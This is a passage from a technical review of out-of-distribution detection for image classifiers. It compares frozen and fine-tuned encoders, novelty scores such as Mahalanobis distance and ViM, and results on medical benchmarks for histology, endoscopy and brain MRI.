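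Tuning can also inflate results. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers used the test images to choose their detectors' settings. These include the paper by Lee and colleagues that introduced the Mahalanobis score. Even the first version of OpenOOD let the OOD training images share classes with the OOD test images, so a detector trained on them had already learned to recognise classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

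Separate classes remove the worst of this leakage, but not all of it. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. On CIFAR-100, training with outliers gave the highest near-OOD AUROC, 88.3%, partly because the outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, several methods that didn't use outliers did better.

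Gutbrod and colleagues split each of their OOD collections into tuning and test images, then tune the detector on the near-OOD tuning images. No image appears in both sets, but the detector is still tuned on examples of the disease or scanner that it will be tested on. A hospital can't get such examples for a disease that nobody has anticipated. Tuning on one kind of shift and testing on another would be stricter.

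Far-OOD sets can be so easy that they don't distinguish between detectors. In one test by Gutbrod and colleagues, the five highest-ranked detectors all had an AUROC of 100% at separating heart and abdominal scans from brain scans. Oh and colleagues criticise earlier pathology studies for using different organs or dyes as OOD images. Such tests are still worth running because a detector that fails them is probably useless, but passing them is weak evidence that a detector will notice an unlisted disease.

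### What to do with a new scanner

The disagreement over whether to flag images from a new scanner extends to how tests are scored. The standard OpenOOD test excludes covariate-shifted images. Its full-spectrum version, which Zhang and colleagues also use, counts them as ID and penalises a detector for flagging them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, summarises the goal as rejecting OOD images while correctly classifying both ordinary and covariate-shifted ID images.

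For ImageNet, the covariate-shifted images include photographs with added noise or blur, drawings and other renditions of the same classes, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Adding them lowered the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious failure, because rejecting a blurry photo of a dog prevents the classifier from giving an answer that might be right.

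The classifier may also misclassify covariate-shifted images. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when they were included, yet the full-spectrum test rewards a detector for accepting all of them. Oh and colleagues therefore want a detector to flag a shifted image only if the classifier gets it wrong, in line with the failure-detection approach of Jaeger and colleagues. The detector should always flag images of unlisted classes.

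Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to measure detection and generalisation separately. They test how well a detector tells covariate-shifted images from ordinary ID images. An AUROC of 90% for separating the new scanner's images from the old one's would be a success in this test but would count against the detector in the full-spectrum test.

Suppose a clinic replaces its scanner, and the classifier is right on 850 of the next 1,000 images. All 1,000 show diseases it was trained to recognize. The table shows, for each test, what a detector with a perfect score would do with these images.

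| Test | Images flagged | Wrong diagnoses that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 | 150 |
| Flag only the errors (Oh and colleagues) | 150 | 0 |
| Separate shifted from ordinary images (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0 |

Flagging only the errors is the best outcome but also the hardest to achieve, because the detector has to predict the classifier's mistakes without knowing the diagnosis. It may also require a different score from the one that best detects unfamiliar classes. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, a convolutional network classified colorectal tissue. Mahalanobis distance detected withheld classes better than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 92.8% against 86.2%. But softmax was much better at finding errors on altered images of familiar classes, with a prediction rejection ratio of 63.5% against 37.9%. Oh and colleagues suggest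 using two scores together, and found that ViM and softmax did about as well as an ensemble of four networks, or better.

Those altered images had artificial blur, colour changes and similar damage, so the result may not carry over to a real change of scanner. A clinic that hasn't yet checked its classifier on the new machine should look at how well a detector separates shifted from ordinary images. Once the clinic knows the classifier works there, the full-spectrum test or the error-based one is more relevant. A study can serve both needs by reporting results on covariate-shifted images separately, along with the classifier's accuracy on them.

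### Building tests from a hospital's own data

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) offer hospitals guidelines for choosing a detector. They worked with intensive-care records from Amsterdam, not images, but much of their advice applies to both. They focus on near-OOD cases, which they consider more relevant in a hospital.

The main idea is to define OOD test groups using the rules that decide which patients belong in the training data. One group is patients who fall outside fixed criteria, such as an age limit. A second is patients who are excluded temporarily, for example because of their current treatment. A third is patients with a new or rare disease, whom researchers can withhold from training if the data already include them. For a skin classifier trained on adults, these groups might be children, patients whose lesions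 are being treated, and patients with a diagnosis left out of training.

The Amsterdam team fitted its detectors to records from patients' last day in intensive care, then tested them on records from earlier days. Records from further before discharge should differ more from the training data, so the AUROC should rise with the number of days. It did for five of the six detectors, and a normalizing flow was almost perfect on records from four to five days before discharge. A graded test like this can expose a faulty detector even when nobody knows what AUROC to expect. The flow also detected confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 90%, much better than likelihoods often achieve on raw images.

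The guidelines also recommend checking whether a detector keeps flagging rare but legitimate classes. An average over all in-distribution images can hide this. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, a detector can flag all of their images and still accept 95% of in-distribution images overall.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also want to know why a detector flags a patient. They use SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the novelty score. If researchers create an OOD group by splitting the data on one feature, that feature should rank highly. Doctors can also check whether the explanations for the most unusual patients make clinical sense. Explanations take time to compute, which matters if staff need the flag immediately. In the Amsterdam test, two of the simpler detectors were almost 30 times faster than the rest at both scoring patients and producing explanations.

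## Which kind of embedding detects novelty better?

Among frozen image encoders, the discriminative ones have detected novelty much better than the generative ones. In the closest comparison, an encoder trained by self-distillation detected unfamiliar photographs far more accurately than a masked autoencoder trained on the same images. Two papers by another group report better results with masked training, but in the first, the masked encoder had also learned from class labels before the test.

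### Two frozen encoders with the same pretraining images

Ding and colleagues compared a masked autoencoder (MAE) with DINO. Both are ViT-B/16 vision transformers that produce embeddings with 768 entries. Both were trained without labels on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which was also the familiar collection in the test. The table gives the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score for both models and for DINOv2, which was trained on many more images.

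| Unfamiliar images | MAE | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 60.5% | 85.3% | 95.1% |
| Textures | 89.0% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 48.0% | 88.3% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet-O (images that fool a classifier) | 68.6% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| Average | 66.6% | 87.3% | 93.1% |

DINO leads the masked autoencoder by about 21 points, and the gap remains large with other scores. The residual score averages 90.0% for DINO and 65.5% for the masked autoencoder, while a diffusion model fitted to the embeddings averages 87.2% and 63.8%. DINO's embeddings still leave many errors, with a nearest-neighbour FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 77.4% for the masked autoencoder.

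The masked autoencoder did well on textures but no better than chance on plants. With the other two scores, its AUROC on plants was only 41% to 42%, meaning that plants tended to be scored as more familiar than ImageNet's own photographs. This is probably because training an encoder to rebuild pixels favours features that record colour, texture and layout. A close-up of a striped surface is unusual in all three, but a plant among leaves resembles the background of many animal photographs in ImageNet. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, and Ding and colleagues did not test it.

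The way the two encoders summarise an image may also matter. DINO's loss compares summaries of whole images, while a masked autoencoder's loss applies to one hidden patch at a time. The masked loss doesn't reward gathering information about an image into a single vector that works well for comparing images by distance. The embedding could therefore contain useful information that a nearest-neighbour score can't use but that further training could make usable.

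DINOv2's lead over DINO is harder to interpret. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, compared with about 1.3 million for DINO, and it divides images into slightly smaller patches. Its advantage could come from the data, the patches or changes to the training method.

Supervised encoders vary widely in how well they detect novelty. A supervised ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes, reached 92.5% with nearest neighbours and 96.4% with a diffusion model that uses the predicted class. DeiT, another supervised encoder with the same architecture, reached only 85.5% with nearest neighbours, slightly below DINO. Ding and colleagues list the same pretraining data for both supervised encoders, so the details of training can matter as much as the choice between labels and self-distillation.

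### The case for masked training

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that reconstruction gives better embeddings than classification because a classifier can ignore whatever doesn't separate its classes. Its follow-up, *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a network that recognises cats by their pointed ears and therefore labels a fox a cat. Masked training often hides the ears, so the network has to learn about the rest of the animal too.

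The argument is plausible as a criticism of narrow classifiers, but it doesn't show that reconstruction gives a better embedding for detecting novelty. An encoder trained to reconstruct images can learn a lot about fur, grass and lighting and still place a fox close to a cat. Contrastive training and self-distillation also have to capture more than the features that separate a few classes.

Like a masked autoencoder, the encoder in the 2023 study receives an image with hidden patches, but it predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The codes come from a discrete VAE, which describes each patch with one entry from a fixed list. Li and colleagues then trained the encoder further on the labels of ImageNet-21K, and then on the labels of the familiar images. They used Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score.

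The table gives the average AUROC for three familiar datasets, including ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes. The first two rows are the encoders the paper compares with its own, and the other four show what each stage of training contributed. Three averages differ from the paper's because the printed ones don't match the individual results.

| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
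|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 98.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | 93.6% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| Masked only | 74.5% | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Masked, then ImageNet-21K labels | 93.1% | 78.2% | 98.5% |
| Masked, then labels of the familiar images | 97.0% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Masked, then both sets of labels | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |

The case for masked training depends on the last row of the table. Masked training alone gave the worst results in the table and was close to chance for ImageNet-30. Frozen masked encoders performed poorly in both this study and that of Ding and colleagues, so the supervised fine-tuning explains most of the disagreement between them.

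Masked training might still be a good preparation for learning from labels. With both sets of labels, the masked encoder beat the classification encoder by 10 points on CIFAR-100, although the two were almost equal on ImageNet-30. However, the classification encoder may have been a weak baseline. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, Li and colleagues' classification encoder reached 93.5%. Fort and colleagues had earlier obtained 95.5% with a supervised vision transformer and 96.2% with a larger network that combined it with a ResNet. The masked encoder's 98.3% is only about two points higher than the best of these.

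Training on ImageNet-21K also makes the test easier, because its 21,000 classes include many of the things later treated as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues used dogs, flowers and food as unfamiliar images for ImageNet-30, and an encoder trained to classify such things can separate them more easily. *MOODv2* acknowledges this problem with the earlier work. Without the ImageNet-21K labels, the masked encoder did worse than the classification encoder on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, and better only on CIFAR-100. This comparison isn't fair to masked training either, because the classification encoder was pretrained on a large labelled collection.

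The individual results also cast doubt on the texture explanation. With masked training alone, the AUROC for flowers against ImageNet-30 was 28.6%, which fits the poor result for plants in the study by Ding and colleagues. But the AUROC for textures was also below chance, at either 29.4% or 42.2%. It is unclear which figure is right because the order of two column headings differs between the paper's tables. Ding and colleagues' masked autoencoder reached 89.0% on textures. The two studies used different masked encoders, scores and familiar images, any of which could have caused the difference.

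One experiment showed a large gain from fine-tuning without any classes to tell apart. Li and colleagues treated a single ImageNet-30 class as familiar and the other 29 as unfamiliar, then fine-tuned the masked encoder on the familiar class alone. Every image had the same label, so an ordinary loss would soon approach zero. They therefore used label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with

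1 − α + α/N

and gives each of the other N − 1 outputs a target of α/N, so the loss can't reach zero. The average AUROC rose from 75.2% to 92.0%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve detection without teaching the encoder to separate classes. It may do so by making the embeddings of familiar images more alike, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

### Masked autoencoders after fine-tuning

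Janiak and colleagues provide a better test of whether masked training is a good preparation for supervised learning. Their encoders include three vision transformers of the same size, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. One was trained as a masked autoencoder before its supervised training, while the other two, ViT and DeiT3, were trained on labels throughout. The table gives their FPR95 (lower is better), averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

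| Score | Masked, then labels | Labels only (ViT) | Labels only (DeiT3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 54.2% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.4% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.5% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.7% | 44.9% | 40.8% |
| ViM | 40.6% | 53.0% | 47.2% |

After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder is no longer at a disadvantage. It detects novelty clearly better than DeiT3 when both use ViM, slightly better with nearest neighbours and about equally well with Mahalanobis distance. DeiT3 is a fairer comparison than ViT because it classifies ImageNet as accurately as the fine-tuned masked autoencoder (83.5%), while ViT reaches only 77.1%. The supervised training recipes still differ, so we can't attribute a gap of a few points to masked training.

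Fine-tuning also helps encoders that weren't pretrained by masking. A vision transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K had an average Mahalanobis FPR95 of 53.2%, and further training on ImageNet-1K reduced it to 35.7%. Training on ImageNet-1K labels also reduced the figure from 53.4% to 37.6% for EVA02, a masked encoder that predicts another network's features instead of pixels. The fine-tuned version of EVA02 also takes images with twice the width and height, which may explain some of the improvement.

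When EVA02 was trained on labels from the broader ImageNet-21K collection instead, whether the training appeared to help depended on the score used. Its FPR95 rose to 56.5% with the Mahalanobis distance but fell from 44.0% to 36.7% with the relative Mahalanobis distance.

These results may not apply to a hospital's own encoder. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, and learning to separate them favors an embedding that preserves many directions. In the earlier study of narrow collections such as colon tissue, fine-tuning DINOv2 made images from other domains much harder to detect, although it helped with unseen classes.

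### Contradictory results for DINOv2

*MOODv2* extends the case for masked training to ImageNet-1K. It uses the same four collections of unfamiliar images as Ding and colleagues but reports very different results for some of the same kinds of encoder. With the ViM score, BEiT, a masked encoder that predicts codes, reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 77.7% for the supervised ViT, 72.1% for the contrastive MoCo v3, and 61.3% for DINOv2.

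By contrast, Ding and colleagues obtained 96.2% for their supervised ViT with ViM, and between 92% and 93% for DINOv2 with three other scores. The training objective can't explain gaps of 18 to 32 points between encoders that share it, so the two groups must have prepared or tested the encoders differently.

Other evidence supports the higher figures for DINOv2. Using ViM, Janiak and colleagues measured a lower average FPR95 for DINOv2 (28.9%) than for the fine-tuned masked autoencoder (40.6%). In *MOODv2* itself, DINOv2 and BEiT tied at 99.98% when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset.

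Part of the problem could be the added classifier that DINOv2 needs for softmax, energy or ViM scores, since a poor classifier would weaken these scores even if the embedding were good. But *MOODv2* also reports an average of only 63.6% for DINOv2 with scores based mainly on the embedding, so the classifier probably isn't the whole explanation.

*MOODv2* is also unclear about the role of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues write that a well-prepared masked encoder needs no additional fine-tuning, yet their algorithm includes fine-tuning on the familiar images. The paper's ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence that masked training produces better embeddings than self-distillation.

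### Generative models of pixels and text

Barkley and colleagues compared published results for generative models of pixels with the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from a single Gaussian fitted to frozen embeddings. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the typicality test had an AUROC of 54.8% and the likelihood ratio had 52.0%. The best of the pixel models compared reached 83.0%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 86.9% with embeddings from a supervised vision transformer, 89.5% with DINO and 95.2% with DINOv2.

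The encoders were trained on far more data than the pixel models. Even DINO learned from about 1.3 million photographs, whereas a pixel model trained on CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of generative training. It does show that using a pretrained encoder works better than modelling a small collection from scratch, which is useful for a hospital to know.

Pixel models can also do better on some pairs of datasets. One method hides parts of an image, fills them in with a diffusion model and measures how much the result differs from the original. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.2%, while the Gaussian reached 76.1% with DINO and 82.9% with DINOv2. But on CIFAR-100 it reached only 60.4%. It also needs about 10,000 network passes per image, while the Gaussian needs one.

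Generative training works better in the same study's tests on text. Qwen3, a family of language models, learned mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and BERT, an older model, learned by filling in hidden words. Both objectives are generative because the model predicts its own input. Barkley and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to frozen embeddings from each and tested it on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, where it had to recognise requests outside the assistant's list of tasks.

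BERT's embeddings gave an AUROC of 79.1%, the best fine-tuned BERT reached 82.1%, and the largest Qwen3 model reached 90.3%. In a second test, which distinguished film-review sentences from other kinds of text, frozen BERT reached 96.5%, the best fine-tuned BERT 98.1%, and the largest Qwen3 model 95.1%.

Frozen generative embeddings can therefore work well, at least for text. Words carry meaning, so a model that predicts them has to learn what a sentence is about, whereas a model can predict many pixels from nearby colours and edges without recognising the object. This may be why the frozen masked autoencoder did so badly on photographs. The study didn't compare Qwen3 with a discriminative text encoder, so its results don't establish which objective is better for text.

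### Density models on discriminative embeddings

Fitting a generative model to discriminative embeddings doesn't reliably improve detection. Ding and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate the density of embeddings within the predicted class, then compared this estimate with other scores on six supervised encoders. The table shows the estimate's average AUROC alongside that of ViM.

| Encoder | Class-conditional diffusion | ViM |
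|---|---|---|
| ViT | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Swin | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| DeiT | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| RepVGG | 83.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50d | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| BiT | 82.8% | 90.9% |

The diffusion model beat all the other scores on ViT by a very small margin, but did worse than ViM on the other five encoders. It trailed ViM most on the three convolutional encoders, whose embeddings have 2,048 or 2,560 entries, against 768 or 1,024 for the transformers. Ding and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may need to be larger to estimate a density in so many dimensions. Giving the diffusion model the predicted class raised its AUROC by only about one point on most encoders.

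### How much the encoder matters

Several studies conclude that the choice of encoder affects detection more than the choice of score. In Ding and colleagues' comparison of self-supervised encoders, the three scores differed by less than three points on any one encoder, while switching from the masked autoencoder to DINOv2 raised the AUROC by more than 26 points.

Janiak and colleagues found large differences over a wider range of encoders. With Mahalanobis distance, the average FPR95 ranged from 25.3% for the best of 21 encoders to 56.5% for the worst. Averaged over the same encoders, nearest neighbours, ViM and three versions of Mahalanobis distance all had FPR95s between 37.6% and 42.3%. Classification accuracy predicted detection performance poorly. An encoder that classified 85.5% of ImageNet images correctly had an FPR95 of 40.2%, while one that classified 78.5% correctly had a lower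 FPR95 of 35.7%.

An encoder that detects novelty well with one score can do poorly with another, and averages can hide this. The version of EVA02 trained on ImageNet-21K labels had an FPR95 of 56.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 32.9% with ViM. In Ding and colleagues' tests on RepVGG, the AUROC was 87.8% with nearest neighbours and 49.1% with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large features before computing a score from the logits.

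Barkley and colleagues examined what happens as encoders become stronger, using 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task, 51 for images and eight for text. They used two scores described earlier, the marginal Mahalanobis distance and the diffusion-based typicality score, which they call ReSCOPED. The table gives the average AUROC for separating a 200-class subset of ImageNet from two hard collections, NINCO and SSB-hard, with three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

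| DINOv3 encoder | Marginal Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Base | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Large | 88.7% | 88.2% |

Moving from the small encoder to the large one improved Mahalanobis detection by 18 points and shrank the gap between the two scores from 9.3 points to 0.5. Both scores are still well below 100% with the large encoder, so they didn't converge simply because they were approaching that limit. They capture about the same amount of information from the large encoder, although another kind of score might capture more.

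The same pattern appeared in text. On the film-review test, Mahalanobis distance reached 93.9% with the smallest Qwen3 model and ReSCOPED reached 76.4%. With the largest model, they reached 95.1% and 94.9%.

Frozen encoders have also come close to fine-tuned ones on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on embeddings from the large DINOv3 model, which needed no fine-tuning or CIFAR-100 labels. The fine-tuned transformer in Fort and colleagues' study reached 95.5%.

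Larger or newer encoders don't always detect novelty better. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, replacing the small DINOv3 with the large one raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 86.4% to 97.0%, but lowered it for house numbers from 99.7% to 98.3%. At the base size, DINOv2 separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than DINOv3 did (95.2% versus 92.3%). None of the image encoders in the study was a masked autoencoder, so the results don't show whether a larger masked autoencoder would perform as well.

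### Which score suits which encoder

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch, with a pretrained vision transformer they fine-tuned. They used CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as familiar collections. For each test, they ranked the detection scores and identified those that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

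Scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, with both VGG-13 and the transformer. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. With VGG-13, energy and the highest logit did well on near-OOD images, while scores based on class prototypes or the distance to a decision boundary did better on more distant ones. With the transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a reconstruction error based on a nonlinear form of principal component analysis.

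Neural collapse is one possible explanation. After training on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, VGG-13 was close to full collapse, so the embeddings of each class clustered tightly around one direction. A score that compares a new image's embedding with these directions can identify embeddings that fall between them. The transformer was further from collapse because it retained more of the variation learned during pretraining, so a single direction described each class less well.

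The training method had a smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and combines the results. It tended to help when there were many classes. On familiar Tiny ImageNet images, it improved the best AUGRC, where lower is better, from 97.1 to 91.4, but on CIFAR-10 it worsened the best score from 3.9 to 4.5.

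Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the embedding matters more than the score. Their ranking method supports the narrower claim that the best score depends on the encoder, because it ranks the scores separately for each network and collection, which removes any difference in overall performance between the two networks. The networks also differ in architecture and pretraining as well as training method, and neither used a generative objective.

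### Differences that prevent a fair comparison

Most comparisons of embeddings change several things at once. DINOv2, DINOv3 and the strongest supervised transformers were trained on much larger collections than the masked autoencoder that Ding and colleagues tested. Larger collections are also more likely to contain the objects meant to be unfamiliar. If an encoder was pretrained on thousands of orchid images, a good result on orchids is weak evidence of how it would handle a disease absent from its pretraining images.

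To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images by masking, self-distillation and classification. They would then have to test each encoder both frozen and after identical fine-tuning, using several scores and unfamiliar classes removed from the pretraining images. Ding and colleagues compared the masked autoencoder with DINO using the same architecture and training images, but only as frozen encoders. Janiak and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders include a masked autoencoder but no version of DINO trained on ImageNet-1K. It is therefore uncertain which of the two would detect novelty better after fine-tuning.

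The masked encoders also differ in what they predict. The masked autoencoder predicts pixels, BEiT predicts codes, and EVA02 predicts features from another network. If that network learned by matching images with captions, EVA02 may have learned partly from a discriminative objective. Good results for EVA02 would then be weak evidence that reconstructing pixels helps detect novelty.

### Predicting detection from the shape of the embeddings

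Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of familiar embeddings that predict how well Mahalanobis distance will work. The best simple predictor they found combines two measurements. The first is the local dimension, the number of directions in which nearby embeddings differ:

m(z) = −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / rₖ)]

Here rⱼ is the distance from z to its jth nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k = 50 nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the kth. The ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms close to zero. If the average logarithm is −0.05, for example, the local dimension is 20. The researchers average m(z) over the familiar images to get m.

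The second measurement is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. With the variances λᵢ in descending order, they fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

Encoders with a lower value of the predictor, m|s|, tended to detect unfamiliar images better. The slope s matters because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. If |s| is 0.01 in an embedding with 768 entries, the first variance on the line is about 2,100 times the last, so the distance gives the last direction about 2,100 times the weight of the first. If |s| is 0.005, the ratio is about 46.

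To see how such weighting can cause errors, let δ be the difference between an embedding and the mean of its class. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

M = ‖δ‖² · W

where W depends only on the direction of δ. Suppose the variances are 9 and 1 in two directions. Deviations of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same length, but W is 1/9 for the first and 1 for the second, so their squared distances are 1 and 9. When W varies greatly among familiar images, some familiar images get high novelty scores and are hard to separate from unfamiliar ones.

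To test whether direction matters, the researchers rotated the deviations at random without changing their lengths. The spread of W changed considerably, which confirms that direction affects how widely familiar images' scores vary. This doesn't show that a narrower spread improves detection, because unfamiliar images' scores might change too.

The predictor has another limitation. Across encoders, a lower product goes with better detection. But when Janiak and colleagues used the product to choose how strongly to normalise a single encoder's embeddings, their rule usually selected the setting with the highest product. They acknowledge that a pattern across encoders need not hold within one. They also used similar measurements to predict how much the scores of familiar images vary, but the median rank correlation was only about 0.54.

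A hospital could calculate the product from its own familiar images and use it to shortlist encoders, but would still need to test those encoders on unfamiliar images. The predictor also hasn't been shown to explain why frozen masked autoencoders do so badly, because the only masked autoencoder in the study had already been trained on ImageNet labels.

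## How well does detection work on medical images?

Detectors usually flag a medical image as out-of-distribution when its body part or imaging technique is absent from the training data. They do much worse when the equipment is the same and only the disease is new. Results also depend on which layer the embedding comes from and whether the encoder was trained on medical images.

### Three medical benchmarks

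OpenMIBOOD, by Gutbrod and colleagues, combines 14 public datasets into three benchmarks: histology (tissue under a microscope), endoscopy (video from inside the body) and brain MRI. Each benchmark has one classifier and tests how well 24 post-hoc detectors recognise images that differ from the classifier's training data.

The histology classifier labels squares of 50 × 50 pixels, cut from slides of tumours, as showing a dividing cell, a cell that only looks like it is dividing, or neither. The endoscopy classifier identifies ten surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder removals and has an eleventh class for frames without an instrument. The brain classifier distinguishes MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of cognitively healthy people.

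| | Histology | Endoscopy | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shifted ID | Same tumour type, two other scanners | Medium and heavy smoke from burning tissue | Another MRI setting; another scanner |
| Near-OOD | Other tumours from people and dogs, mostly with another scanner or laboratory too | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and robotic pig-kidney surgery | Strokes; brain tumours; CT scans |
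| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps; cataract surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

The classifiers are only moderately accurate, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on familiar images of 82% for histology, 80% for endoscopy and 74% for brain MRI. All three started from weights pretrained on photographs or videos, and fine-tuning on the medical images updated every layer. As the earlier colon tissue results showed, fine-tuning on such narrow data can remove much of the information about scanners and stains from an embedding.

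### Results for new diseases and instruments

The table gives the near-OOD AUROC and average FPR95 for seven of the detectors that use only outputs from the end of the network. Random scores would give an FPR95 of about 95%.

| Novelty score | Histology | Endoscopy | Brain MRI | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 48.8% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% | 49.9% |
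| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 62.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 92.3% |

Softmax confidence and energy were nearly useless. ViM did best of the seven methods, but at the usual threshold it still accepted almost half of the near-OOD images. The relative Mahalanobis distance, designed for near-OOD images, did worse than the plain distance on all three benchmarks. Many of these near-OOD images also differ from the familiar ones in scanner, stain or hospital. Such differences may appear in shared directions, which the relative distance largely cancels.

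Detectors that use the embedding tended to do better on the medical images, while those that use logits or probabilities tended to do better on ImageNet photographs. ViM, which uses both, came closest to working on both kinds of image, with an AUROC of 72.1% on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and usually belong to fewer classes, so their embeddings may form more compact groups, but they leave the explanation for future research. Pixel brightness did vary less in the histology and endoscopy images, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 compared with 0.23 in ImageNet, but brightness alone is weak evidence of how embeddings are arranged.

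Results also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. ViM was nearly perfect on brain MRI, but no detector in the table exceeded 65.8% on histology.

The brain result is less impressive than it looks because the stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, so the hospital and scanner changed along with the disease. ViM had an average AUROC of 98.8% on the two covariate-shifted sets, where the possible diagnoses were unchanged, so its AUROC on the new scanner alone must have been at least 97.6%. A score this sensitive to the scanner can flag a stroke scan from another hospital without responding to the stroke.

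### The 96.1% of the multi-layer ensemble

Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis score did far better than the other detectors, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 12.0%. On histology, its AUROC was 91.8%, 26 points above the next best detector.

In OpenMIBOOD, the logistic regression that sets the layer weights was trained on examples from the same near-OOD collections as the test images. It could therefore give more weight to the layers that reveal the particular scanners, stains and instruments in the test.

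The ensemble's performance also depends heavily on covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues compared two of the near-OOD histology sets. One contains another type of human tumour, imaged at the same institution and with the same scanner as the training images. The other contains a tumour from another species, imaged at a different institution with a different scanner. The ensemble separated the second set from the familiar images almost perfectly but did much worse on the first, where only the tumour type had changed.

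Early layers probably explain the difference, because they respond to edges, shapes and colours that a new scanner can alter. When only the scanner changed, the ensemble had an AUROC of 99.2% on histology, against 59.7% for ViM. The network therefore contained information about the scanner, but most of it was missing from the final embedding, or at least ViM couldn't use it there. The ensemble could be a good choice for a clinic that mainly wants to know when its scanner has changed, but its 96.1% is not the rate at which it detects new diseases.

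### Confident mistakes in surgical video

The endoscopy benchmark produced results that the usual grading of near and far would not predict.

| Novelty score | Smoke | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 65.1% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| ViM | 72.4% | 81.1% | 55.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 56.0% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.1% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 32.0% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
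| Energy | 32.0% | 40.2% | 34.3% |

Images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery were harder to detect as out-of-distribution than images of unfamiliar instruments for every detector except the ensemble. Nearest neighbours, softmax and energy tended to score the polyp and cataract images as more familiar than new images from the gallbladder operations.

One reason is that the classifier gave its "no instrument" class higher scores on the polyp images than on familiar frames. A picture of the bowel may contain no surgical instrument, so that answer can be correct even though the image comes from a different procedure. A detector based on confidence then has no low score to flag. This is acceptable in software that only counts instruments, but not in software that works only if the images come from a gallbladder operation. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the detectors on near-OOD examples,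 which may have made the settings less suitable for far-OOD images.

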